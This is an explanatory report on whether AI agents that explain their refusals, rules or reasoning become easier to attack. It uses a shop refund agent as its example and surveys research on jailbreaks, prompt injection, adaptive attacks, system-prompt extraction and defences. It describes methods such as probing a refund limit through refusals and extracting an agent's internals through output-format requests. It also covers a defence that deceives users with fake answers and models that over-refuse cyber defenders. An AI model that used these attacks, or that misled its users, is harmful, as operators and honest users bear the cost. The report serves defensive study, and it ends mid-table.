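# Do AI Agents That Explain Themselves Become Easier to Attack?

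## What an agent reveals about itself and how an attacker could use it

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a browser, an email account or a database, as well as answering in text. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Because agents work with some independence, users want to know why an agent refused a request, and the staff who oversee it want to know how it reached a decision. Most agents can at least partly explain themselves by describing their rules, giving reasons for a refusal and showing their reasoning. Self-explanation covers anything an agent reveals about its own rules, refusals or decisions, whether someone asked for it, the agent volunteered it or it leaked. An attacker can also read this information and use it to plan the next attempt.

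### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses an agent for customer service. The agent can look up orders, read web pages and issue refunds of up to $200. It must pass larger refunds to a member of staff, and customers do not know the limit. This arrangement is ordinary. BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows* reports that OpenAI advises developers to have agents hand high-risk decisions, such as large refunds, to people.

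The $200 rule is in the system prompt, the instructions that the operator (here, the shop) places before every conversation and usually does not show to the user. System prompts set out the model's role, safety policies, answer format and limits on tool use, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026). When a customer asks for a $340 refund, the model first writes a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the step-by-step text that comes before an answer. It might note there that $340 is over the limit and that a person has to decide. Then it replies or calls a tool.

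*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a cycle. At each step the model receives the system prompt, the user's task and a record of everything it has done and read so far. It produces text and possibly tool calls, and the results of those calls are added to the record for the next step. The paper treats the parties who supply the system prompt and the user's task as trusted, but tool results can come from any source.

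A guardrail is any measure meant to stop a model from producing forbidden output or taking forbidden actions. The sentence about $200 is a rather weak guardrail because it works only if the model obeys it. The shop could add a second model to screen messages. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Uber, describes a system that checks each request before it reaches the agent and each answer before it reaches the customer. Or the shop could rely on ordinary software, such as a refund tool that will not pay out more than $200 or one that pauses until a person approves. OpenAI offers developers this approval feature for sensitive tool calls.

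Two kinds of attacker might try to get around all this. One is a dishonest customer who talks to the agent directly. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to break its own safety rules. The other attacker never talks to the agent and instead uses a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions that a third party plants in material the agent reads. For example, an agent checking whether a parcel arrived might open a courier's web page where someone has planted instructions to redirect the agent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two attacks by whose intent the attacker defies, the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection.

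The distinction matters in practice. He and colleagues point out that an agent can deal with a jailbreak by refusing. Under an injection, the customer's request is legitimate, so the agent has to ignore the planted text and still use the rest of the courier's page to finish the job. The two categories overlap in some cases. A survey of attacks on agents by Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) also counts an injection as a jailbreak when it gets past an explicit safety policy. A $200 refund limit is a business rule, which some researchers would not classify under safety. But a customer who talks the agent past that limit is in the same position as a jailbreaker and sees the same things, so evidence about jailbreaks still applies to the shop.

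### Four channels and who sees them

Self-explanation reaches people by four routes, and each has its own normal audience.

| Channel | In the shop | Customer | Shop | Owner of a web page the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals with reasons | A reply that the refund is too large for the agent to approve | Sees it | Sees it in the logs | Does not see it |
| System prompt | The $200 limit and the duty to pass on larger claims | Does not see it unless it leaks | Wrote it | Does not see it |
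| Reasoning trace | The model's working on this particular claim | Sees all of it, a summary or nothing, depending on the product | Usually sees some or all of it | Does not see it |
| Stated values and policies | The returns policy, the model developer's published principles, the agent's own account of what it will and won't do | Sees them | Sees them | Sees whatever is public |

An agent's outputs can reveal its boundaries. Users sometimes recover a system prompt, in whole or in substance, from the model's outputs, which is called prompt extraction. The security project OWASP lists the ten main risks for applications of language models. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that the 2026 edition of the list widened its entry on leaked system prompts to include any behind-the-scenes text that an attacker can read back. Even a terse refusal can reveal a boundary. If an agent pays $150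 but declines to pay $340, the customer learns something about its limit before it gives any reason.

The last column of the table is reassuring to some extent. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes an attacker of this kind, who can put text into an email, a file or a database cell but cannot observe the user's request, the system prompt or the settings of the defence. Such a person learns that an injection worked only if its effects reach them. But the same person could also open a customer account and study the agent by using it. Much of the research assumes that the attacker has this kind of access or better. In experiments by He and colleagues, the attacker could query the agent repeatedly and watch what it did each time, including its tool calls. Success rates from such experiments apply to an attacker with a good copy of the agent to practise on, and they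 probably overstate what a stranger with one planted web page could do.

### The attacker's loop

Most serious attacks take more than one message. The attacker tries something, observes the response, revises the attempt and repeats. Attacks that change in response to the target's reactions are called adaptive, and Nasr and colleagues find that most of them follow this loop, whether a person, a language model or a training algorithm makes the revisions.

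Self-explanation matters at the second step. A customer who gets a bare "no" learns only that the attempt failed, while one who also gets a reason may learn which condition it failed on, and so which part of the story to change. Nayan and colleagues list denial messages among the things an attacker learns from. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) takes the idea furthest, treating the whole attack as a learning process. On that view, a defender can try to reduce both the chance that any given attempt succeeds and how much the attacker learns from each reply.

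Still, some automated attackers need very little information, training only on whether each attempt worked. Making many attempts has also become easier. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran sixteen attacking agents at once, in eight teams that shared notes and compared their best results, with up to 320 attempts at each goal.

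Attackers also differ in what they know before they begin. Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026), in *AlcaTRAz*, separate three levels:

- A defence-unaware attacker does not know that any defence exists. In the shop, this is a customer who assumes the agent can refund anything.
- A defence-aware attacker knows there is a defence but not its details: the customer knows that some limit applies.
- A rule-aware attacker knows the exact rules, here the $200 figure and what happens above it.

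Explanations can teach an attacker more about an agent's defences. One reasoned refusal makes an unaware customer defence-aware, and a leaked system prompt makes that customer rule-aware. Reš and colleagues treat the rule-aware attacker as the worst case and claim no robustness against it. Their experiments test only unaware attackers, so they don't show how much the extra knowledge would help.

Knowing a defence's rules at the outset and learning from replies are separate advantages for an attacker, but security papers call both "adaptive", a usage that He and colleagues criticise. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) reports tests of each against a defence for medical AI systems. Attacks built with knowledge of the defence succeeded in 3–14% of cases, while an attacker who rewrote the text after each answer, up to five times, succeeded in 27–35%. The rewriting attack was also stronger with the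 defence switched off, succeeding in 54–84% of cases against 19–52% for the others, so the comparison cannot show whether replies help an attacker more than knowing the rules.

### Measuring what an explanation adds

The attack success rate is the share of attack goals that an attacker achieves within a stated number of attempts. The attack resistance rate is 100% minus the success rate. Suppose the shop's testers pick 100 refunds that the agent should not grant and allow ten attempts at each. If they obtain 18 of the refunds, the success rate is 18% and the resistance rate is 82%, regardless of how many individual messages failed, because both rates count goals rather than messages.

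Disclosure gain is the attack success rate when the attacker has a piece of information minus the rate when it doesn't, with the attacker, the wording and the number of attempts held equal. "Wording" here means the text the experimenters supply: the forbidden request, the attacker's instructions and any opening script. An informed attacker will still write different messages from an uninformed one, because that is how the information affects the success rate.

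Suppose each attempt on the refund agent has a 2% chance of success when the agent refuses without giving reasons, and a 3% chance when it gives reasons. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance of success for a single attempt.

| Attempts per goal | Success without reasons | Success with reasons | Disclosure gain |
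|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% | 1 point |
| 10 | 18% | 26% | 8 points |
| 40 | 55% | 70% | 15 points |
| 200 | 98% | 100% | 2 points |

So with ten attempts each, the reasons are worth 8 percentage points. Suppose, though, that a careless tester gives the attacker without reasons twenty attempts and the attacker with reasons ten. The first now succeeds 33% of the time and the second 26%, and explanations appear to make the agent safer. Swap the numbers of attempts and the benefit to the attacker looks far too large. The table has a second lesson, which is that no piece of information has a single disclosure gain. With one attempt there is hardly any room for a difference, and with 200 both attackers get nearly everything. (Real attempts are not independent and some goals are much harder than others, so actual curves will be less smooth than this.)

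Mistakes of this kind happen in published work. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a paper that called one jailbreak method better than another because it had a success rate of 89% rather than 31%. The higher rate was based on the best of 392 responses to each request, while the lower rate was based on a single response. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

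A change in the attacker's wording can also be mistaken for an effect of disclosure. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a retail agent much like the one in the example, using simulated customers who pursued forbidden outcomes. Against Claude Opus 4.8, customers with a goal but no prepared strategy caused failures in 12% of tasks, while customers with a tailored story and a set of persuasion tactics caused failures in 28%. Neither kind of customer had seen the agent's rules. If an experiment disclosed the rules and improved the script at the same time, a 16-point increase in the failure rate could be wrongly attributed to disclosure.

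The choice of attacker can matter even more. In experiments by Kurakin and colleagues where the attacker could not see the target's reasoning, replacing one attacking model with a stronger one raised the success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 attempts from 27% to 66%.

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) comes close to isolating how much an attacker gains from knowing an agent's policy. Its attacking system targeted an airline's customer-service agent, and one component read the airline's policy and picked out the parts relevant to the request. The full system succeeded in 70% of conversations, compared with 55% without that component. Both sides used GPT-4o, now an old model. The 15-point difference is the combined effect of having the policy and analyzing it, and it is a rough figure because the test used only 20 tasks with four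 runs each.

Attackers can use explanations, but it is still unclear how much each of the four channels adds to what the same attacker could achieve without it in the same number of attempts. Even without access to the policy, the system prompt or the list of tools, the scripted customers of Hashemi Rad and colleagues caused failures in 28–48% of tasks across six models. These figures somewhat overstate the attackers' success, because they include cases where the agent resisted the forbidden request and then failed to complete a legitimate one. The customers could also read every reply, including refusals, so the figures don't show what attackers would achieve against an agent that explained nothing.

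## How refusals guide repeated attacks

A customer can find the shop's exact refund limit from yes-or-no answers alone. Suppose the limit is a whole number of dollars between $1 and $1,000, and the customer knows nothing else. A request for $501 splits the possibilities in half, since a yes means the limit is at least $501 and a no means it is $500 or less. Each later request splits the remaining possibilities in the same way. Ten answers are enough, because ten halvings can separate 2^10 = 1,024 possibilities. If the limit is $200, the customer would request $501, $251, $126, $189, $220, $204, $196, $200, $202 and $201, after which only $200 is left.

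If the first refusal includes the agent's $200 approval limit, the customer learns it from one answer instead of ten. A customer who is told only a broad category, such as the size of the claim, knows what to vary but still has to find the limit by halving. The nine extra questions make the attack harder to carry out and easier to notice. Four of the ten answers above are yeses, so the customer needs several orders to claim on, and ten claims that close in on $200 look odd in the shop's logs, while a single refusal with a reason looks ordinary.

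### Rules that have no number line

Halving works on a money limit because of features that most rules lack. Amounts come in order, so a refusal at $251 rules out every larger amount. The answers are also consistent, and the customer can always request an amount that has an even chance of approval.

If a rule forbids paying claims that seem dishonest, a customer has no scale of dishonesty to search. Rewording a claim changes its tone, detail and story together, so if the answer changes, the customer cannot tell which change mattered. The model might also refuse a claim and later accept the same one. Even an exact copy of the rule would not show where the model misapplies it.

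The attacker learns much less from each answer when yes and no are far from equally likely. If an answer is yes with probability *p*, it carries on average −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits of information. At *p* = 50% that is one bit, enough to halve the remaining possibilities. At *p* = 2%, the success rate in the earlier example, it is about 0.14 bits, so the attacker needs about seven such answers to learn as much as from one question about the limit with even odds.

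Nasr and colleagues ran into this problem when they built an automated attack. When the score recorded only success or failure, the search was close to random, so they also gave the attacking model the target's text replies and a rating from 1 to 10 by another model. An attacker can still succeed with less feedback. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes an automated attack that got past some of the strongest deployed classifiers by learning only whether they flagged each message, though it triggered a great many flags in the process.

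An attacker who knows why a request was refused has fewer changes to try. Suppose the shop refuses refunds on eight grounds and exactly one applies to this claim. A customer who isn't given the reason and changes one part of the story at a time will need four or five tries on average to reach the right part, while a customer who is given the reason will need only one. This assumes that the customer can change what the reason identifies. A customer told "your order is more than 30 days old" gains little if they can't alter the date in the shop's database, but one told "you haven't explained what was wrong with the item" can come up with a better story.

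### Attackers that read the refusal

Two methods from 2023 automated this process. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a second language model acts as the attacker. It sends a request, revises it in response to the refusal and tries again, while a scorer rates each reply. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) works on several versions of the request at once. It generates variations of each promising version, drops the weak ones and continues from the rest.

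Both methods still sometimes work on recent models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran TAP on 7,826 harmful requests against each of three Anthropic models. TAP succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. PAIR, which Franco tried on fewer requests, succeeded on 7.7% against Opus 4.8. Fixed disguises, which are not adapted to the model's replies, include encodings and stock role-play. They succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts on the two models where Franco tested them.

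That difference may not come from reading the replies. A single persuasive rewording, with no feedback, succeeded on 7.6% of requests against Fable 5.1, almost as many as TAP. The same technique succeeded on only 0.4% against Fable 5, so how much an attacker needs feedback appears to depend on the model.

### Twelve defences

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Three of the defences add protective wording to the prompt, three retrain the model on known attacks, four place a separate detector around the model, and two depend on a test that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

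The attackers had more information than a stranger dealing with a real shop would. The automated search received the target's replies and, when it faced a detector, the detector's verdict and confidence score. Another attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, had the methods section of the paper describing each defence. More than 500 people in a contest could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, though they were not told which defences they faced.

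The table gives results for prompt injections in AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks. "Fixed" attacks use one stock text, and "Adaptive" attacks use the automated search, with up to 800 attempts at each goal.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
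| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden test) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The other defences did no better. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B, rose from 5% to 96%. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which optimizes the protective wording, 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model, and in every case tested against StruQ, another retraining method. Against Data Sentinel, the second hidden-test defence, the attacker could redirect the model about as well as with no defence.

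These increases are large, but the table doesn't show how much of them came from the information disclosed in replies. The adaptive attacker had hundreds of attempts and better wording as well as feedback, while the fixed attacker had a single text. On the undefended GPT-5 Mini, for example, the fixed text never worked, while the adaptive attack succeeded three times in four.

One comparison in the paper comes closer to isolating the effect of information. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacking model had no information that the defence existed, and 95% of the time when it had full access to MELON's paper and code. That 19-point gain came from advance information about the defence rather than from refusals.

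### How much the replies are worth

A better test gives two attackers the same number of attempts but lets only one remember its earlier attempts. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) includes this test in a larger set of experiments where a model does a small office task, such as reviewing code, and the attacker controls one of its inputs. The defending model keeps no memory between attempts. In the main experiments, first attempts succeeded 0–1% of the time. Within fifteen attempts, the success rates reached 7.9% against Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

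To test whether memory made the difference, Jain and colleagues removed the attacker's record of earlier rounds in three of the tasks. Attackers succeeded in 13 of 36 contests with the record and in none without it, although they still had fifteen attempts each. The sample is small, but a gap of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

However, the record contained the attacker's own earlier messages and the scorer's feedback as well as the refusals. An attacker that cannot see its earlier messages may send much the same thing fifteen times. The benefit also depended heavily on the attacker. Claude Opus 4.6 won 11 of its 18 contests with the record, and GPT-5.4 won 2 of 18.

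In *Reasoning-Augmented Conversation for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models*, Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe an attack with a component that works out why each failed exchange failed and rewrites the request. Removing this component lowered the success rate by up to 12 percentage points, or six of the 50 test requests, on three open models from 2024. The drop measures the combined effect of the diagnosis and the rewriting.

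Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* that accurate refusals help attackers by giving them a reliable check on each attempt. In an experiment reported in an appendix, they ran PAIR against a model behind an input filter. The cumulative success figures over five steps were 12%, 26%, 36%, 80% and 100%.

The figure reaches 100% because it counts only attacks that eventually succeeded. If every attempt at a given request had the same chance of working, at least 20% of these successes should have come on the first step and at least 60% within three. The actual figures were 12% and 36%, so the attempts improved as they went along. It is unclear whether the refusals caused this improvement, because Zhao and colleagues ran no comparison in which the attacker had to rewrite without seeing the refusals. The pattern also may not hold for newer models. In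 Franco's tests, most successes came within one or two rewrites, and further rounds added little.

None of these three experiments compares refusals that give reasons with refusals that don't. That comparison would be fairly easy to run. After the agent decided to refuse, the experimenter would show the attacker the refusal either with or without its reason, keeping all else equal. *FORK* (2026) addresses a closely related problem. Its method reviews attacks on a guardrail and sorts the facts in the guardrail's messages into those that helped legitimate work recover and those that were unnecessary or exploitable. This sorting does not measure a disclosure gain, and no study seems to have directly measured what a stated reason adds.

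### Answering with a false success

If refusals guide attackers, a defender could stop sending refusals. Zhao and colleagues propose ProAct, a system that replaces a refusal with harmless text made to look like the output of a successful jailbreak. The attacking program classifies the text as a success and stops.

The idea rests on two scoring functions. Each takes a reply and returns 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it is not. The attacker's own judge is *S*ⱼ. The true score, which the attacker cannot see, is *S*g. An automated attacker searches for requests that make *S*ⱼ equal 1. ProAct looks for replies that maximize the expected value of

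*S*ⱼ × (1 − *S*g).

This product is 1 only when the attacker's judge marks a harmless reply as a successful attack. It is 0 for an ordinary refusal, because *S*ⱼ is 0, and for a real jailbreak, because *S*g is 1.

The system works in three steps:

1. A language model checks whether the protected model has refused. If it hasn't, the reply goes to the user unchanged.
2. If it has, a second model receives a short summary of the topic and writes a fake answer. It never sees the original request, which lowers the risk that it writes something harmful. Typical fakes contain meaningless strings presented as encoded instructions.
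3. A third model, standing in for the attacker's judge, decides whether the fake looks harmful. If it doesn't, the third model's reasons go back to the second model for another try, until a fake passes or the attempts run out.

Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct on six models with four attacks and four sets of harmful requests. The attacks' success rate fell below 5% in half of the 96 combinations, and the largest drop was from 94% to 0%. ProAct was less effective on AIR-Bench, a set of requests based on regulations and company policies. In the table, DAGR is another automated attack that searches for a single request that works, and X-Teaming is an attack carried out over a whole conversation. Each cell shows the success rate without ProAct, then with it.

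| Attack | Qwen-7B | Llama-8B | Qwen-32B | GPT-OSS | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 74% → 1% | 16% → 0% | 76% → 2% | 7% → 0% | 75% → 2% | 0% → 0% |
| TAP | 85% → 17% | 2% → 0% | 87% → 21% | 13% → 0% | 83% → 7% | 0% → 0% |
| DAGR | 92% → 27% | 83% → 23% | 92% → 37% | 91% → 7% | 85% → 39% | 24% → 5% |
| X-Teaming | 97% → 78% | 95% → 74% | 95% → 80% | 89% → 11% | 96% → 23% | 49% → 28% |

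ProAct stops nearly all PAIR attacks, but X-Teaming still succeeds 74–80% of the time on three of the models. This is probably because ProAct acts only after a refusal, so an attacker who never provokes one receives the real answer. Tests that added an output filter as a second trigger for the fake responses support this explanation. On GPT-4.1-mini, X-Teaming succeeded 26% of the time with the filter alone and never with the filter and ProAct together.

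The GPT-OSS figure also seems to overstate how well ProAct works. These figures come from samples of 100 requests. X-Teaming succeeded against GPT-OSS with ProAct on 11% of the sample, but on 30% of the full set of 3,817 requests.

### Problems with lying to attackers

ProAct cannot distinguish attackers from other users whom the model refuses, so it gives them all fake answers. Some will have legitimate requests, like the cyber defenders in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), whom models refused in 12.2% of 2,390 conversations. After a plain refusal, these users can rephrase or look elsewhere. After a fake answer, they may spend hours trying to decode nonsense, or come to more harm if they rely on it. Users who know that an agent does this also have less reason to trust its real answers.

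Zhao and colleagues report no loss of usefulness, but they measured usefulness with IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions about things like length and format. Models have little reason to refuse such requests, so the test hardly measures ProAct's effect on the people it would mislead.

An attacker who knows about the defence can also check apparent successes by other means. In the formula, the product shrinks to zero as *S*ⱼ gets closer to *S*g, which leaves ProAct nothing to exploit. Attack researchers already do this. Franco sent every apparent success to five judge models from different companies and counted it only if four agreed. Of the successes that PAIR's own scorer had flagged against Opus 4.8, 15.5% survived. This low rate shows that a scorer inside an attack is easy to fool, which helps the defence, but also that an attacker can catch many of the scorer's mistakes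 with a second check.

It is uncertain how well the fakes would survive such a check. In the main experiments, GPT-4.1-mini served as both the attacker's judge and the stand-in judge, which makes the attacker easier to fool than it might otherwise be. In a separate test with GPT-5 as the judge, the fakes still scored an average of 4.5 out of 5 for compliance, so a stronger judge is not necessarily enough to detect them. But an attacker can also try to use the answer, which will not work if the text is meaningless. Zhao and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about ProAct, and the record of the twelve defences above gives little reason to assume that it would hold against one. ProAct would still make attacks slower and more expensive, because the attacker would need to check every apparent success.

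The trick is less useful for an agent that takes actions. If the refund agent falsely confirms a $340 refund, a dishonest customer can discover the lie by checking a bank statement. If the agent wrongly refuses an honest customer and sends the same false confirmation, that customer will wait for money that isn't coming. And someone who has planted instructions on a courier's web page may never see the agent's reply.

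### Refusing honestly and remembering

A defender can also keep refusing but make each refusal less useful for the next attempt. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, the attackers remembered earlier rounds and the defending model did not, which gave the attackers a large advantage. When the defender could also see the earlier rounds, attack success fell from 57% to 31%, with the attacker's instructions unchanged. Access to earlier rounds helps only while the attacker stays in the same conversation or the shop can link one conversation to the next.

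*Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) describes a defence that does not need to link conversations. A small model rewrites each incoming message before the main model sees it. When the main model refuses a message, the system treats that message as harmful and trains the rewriter further, so that the main model should also refuse slight variations. Against AutoDAN, an attack that evolves its messages by repeated mutation, a harmfulness score was 0.67 with no defence, 0.40 with a rewriter that had stopped learning, and 0.23 with one that kept learning.

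The method deceives nobody, but it inherits the main model's mistakes, because a legitimate message that the model wrongly refuses becomes training data for more refusals. Kaneko and colleagues counter this by mixing harmless examples into the training, and in their tests the answers to harmless questions improved.

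## How hidden instructions leak and what they are worth to an attacker

A customer who finds the shop's refund limit by repeatedly halving the range needs ten answers to learn one number. The system prompt contains that number and everything else the shop has told the agent, including rules that halving can't find, such as what makes a claim suspicious. A customer who can get the agent to repeat its system prompt may learn all of it from one answer.

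### Why a model can repeat its instructions

The shop's rules, the customer's message and the contents of any web page reach the model as one sequence of text, with labels showing who supplied each part. Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) point out in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* that these labels are only conventions. The model can draw on anything in the sequence as it writes each piece of its answer. An agent needs this ability for ordinary work, such as quoting the returns policy or copying an order number into a tool call, and it needs no other ability to repeat the system prompt.

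Training usually prevents hidden instructions from leaking. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks text from web pages and tools. If the system prompt includes an instruction to keep the agent's rules private and a customer asks to see them, a model that follows the hierarchy declines. But this behavior is learned, and it can fail when a request is unlike those in the training data.

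Nayan and colleagues distinguish verbatim leaks, near-verbatim leaks and semantically equivalent leaks, which give the attacker the same content in other words. An attacker can also reconstruct that content from the agent's behaviour. Someone who finds the $200 limit by repeatedly halving the range has recovered part of the system prompt, even though the agent never mentioned it. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in the 2025 OWASP list, warns that people will almost certainly work out many of an application's rules just by using it.

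The exact text of the instructions is usually more useful to an attacker than a reconstruction, because it includes tool names and rules the attacker would not have thought to test. But a reconstruction shows what the agent actually does, which may differ from what its instructions require, and it is harder to block. A filter that stops any output overlapping with the system prompt will catch a verbatim copy, but not the series of approvals and refusals from which an attacker can infer the rules.

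Leaks are also hard to measure, because overlap in wording is a poor guide to meaning. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, give the example of a prompt that tells an agent to open the user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarize them. A "recovered" version that told the agent to refuse these tasks scored 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a common measure of overlapping wording. A version with the right meaning but a different format scored 27. Li and colleagues therefore also measure the share of structural keywords that an attacker recovers. These include the agent's role, its tool names and its constraints.

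### Sydney and the custom GPTs

In 2023, users got Microsoft's new Bing Chat assistant to repeat its system prompt, which revealed its internal code name, Sydney. The leaked prompt included an instruction to keep the prompt secret. According to LLM Armor's *LLM07*, other people reproduced the leak within hours.

Later that year OpenAI let its customers build custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions, files and tools. *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (2023) describes extraction attempts on more than 200 of them. Most of these GPTs revealed both their system prompts and their uploaded files. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) examined 14,904 custom GPTs and found 92.2% vulnerable to prompt extraction. The rate was between 89% and 95% in every category.

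In *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025) extracted the instructions of top-ranked GPTs in more than 80% of their attempts. All of their attacks on custom tools and uploaded files succeeded.

These surveys cover thousands of applications but very few models. Custom GPTs run on a handful of OpenAI models within the same framework, so a technique that works on one will probably work on most of the others. The leaks are not confined to OpenAI's store, though. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues point to public collections of prompts that strangers extracted from more than 30 commercial products, including the coding tools Cursor and Replit. (Some companies publish their prompts deliberately.)

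### One secret and 363 models

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues instead tested many models in one application. Their study, Nevan, covered all 363 distinct text models available in October 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies. They gave each model the same short system prompt, which contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form.

The attacker was an AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and a researcher guided it for most of the campaign. It could send any message, read the reply and try again. An attack counted as a success only if the exact code appeared in a reply, so nobody had to judge whether a partial leak mattered.

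The attacker obtained the code from 296 models, or 82% of the catalogue and 86% of the models it could test. It failed with 50, and the other 17 were unusable, for example because they produced only audio. Including four models that the attacker targeted later, at least 272 of 300 successful conversations consisted of a single message, though failed attempts often came before it.

The newest models from the largest American companies did much better than the rest. The table gives some examples.

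| Developer | Gave up the code | Did not give up the code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 | Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash, 3.8 Flash |
| xAI | Grok 4.3, Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6, Grok 4.7 |
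| DeepSeek | V4 Pro, V4.1 Flash | None |

The attacker held about 2,700 further conversations, most of them with the remaining models, and obtained only one more code. That suggests real resistance, but keeping the code secret does not prove that a model follows the hierarchy reliably. GPT-5 kept its code secret, while three of its successors revealed theirs. Hermes 3 405B, an open model built on Llama 3.1, also kept its code secret, but the 70-billion-parameter version did not.

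A successful leak also proves little. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues stress that it shows a model followed a user's request over its system prompt at least once. It doesn't show that the model would leak consistently, or that it would leak something it recognized as sensitive. The code had no stated purpose, and models may be less likely to reveal a password.

There is some evidence that agents leak passwords less readily than other personal data. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025), Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues planted instructions in the data that a simulated banking agent read. Injections that requested only the customer's password failed on five of the six models, while many requests for balances and addresses succeeded. This is little comfort to the shop, because "refunds over $200 go to a member of staff" looks more like an ordinary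 business fact than a password.

### Leaks around the prompt

An agent can keep its system prompt secret and still reveal most of what an attacker wants. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a test by the security company Quarkslab of a client's customer-support assistant. The testers made more than 200 attempts, and the first 129 got nothing. The assistant refused every direct question about itself and never disclosed its system prompt.

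The requests that finally worked were about the form of the assistant's answers, not about the assistant itself. The replies contained its tool calls, its safety classifier's verdicts, the names of the smaller agents it was made of, and internal procedures written for support staff.

El Yadini's explanation is that the guardrail checked only questions, not answers. The guardrail was a passage in the system prompt listing what the model should decline, and a question about a claim gave it no reason to decline. The surrounding software then sent whatever the model wrote straight to the user.

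The classifier's verdicts may be more useful to an attacker than the prompt. An assistant that leaks them gives an ordinary user part of the feedback that Nasr and colleagues' automated search got from detectors. However, the Quarkslab test covers only one assistant, and its model is unknown. The published demonstrations come from a replica running on GPT-4.1-mini, and El Yadini presents them as evidence of how the leak works, not how often it happens.

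Refusals can leak protected information too. In *Subjects, Not Authors*, Lee and Lee (2026) studied agents that handle trade documents with protected fields. They ran 895 trials, across nine combinations of model and settings, in which a user tried to obtain a protected value from a model that had already read it. The value appeared in the final answer 52 times, and in 27 of those answers the model quoted the value while refusing to disclose it. The shop's agent would do the same if it said that it could not discuss its $200 approval limit.

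These values were data fields rather than system prompts, but in both cases the model repeats something it has read. Only about 6% of trials leaked a value, and three of the nine combinations never did. Still, a tester who counts every refusal as a successful defence would miss more than half of these leaks. The result also shows that giving reasons for a refusal is risky, because the most natural way to explain what one can't reveal is to mention it.

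Models can also reveal protected values to honest customers. In a related experiment by Lee and Lee, 5 of 220 answers to harmless requests included a protected value that the request didn't call for. All five came from a single open-weight model.

### What an extracted prompt adds to an attack

How much does an attacker gain from a leaked prompt? Li and colleagues tried to answer this in November 2026. They assembled 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity and gave them to GPT-4o. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

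| Level | Contents | Typical length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A role for the model to play | 100 tokens |
| 2 | A role, plus an output format or tools | 250 tokens |
| 3 | Role, format, tools and multi-step logic | 500 tokens |
| 4 | The same, plus defences against extraction | 600 tokens |
| 5 | Prompts from real commercial services | Over 4,000 tokens |

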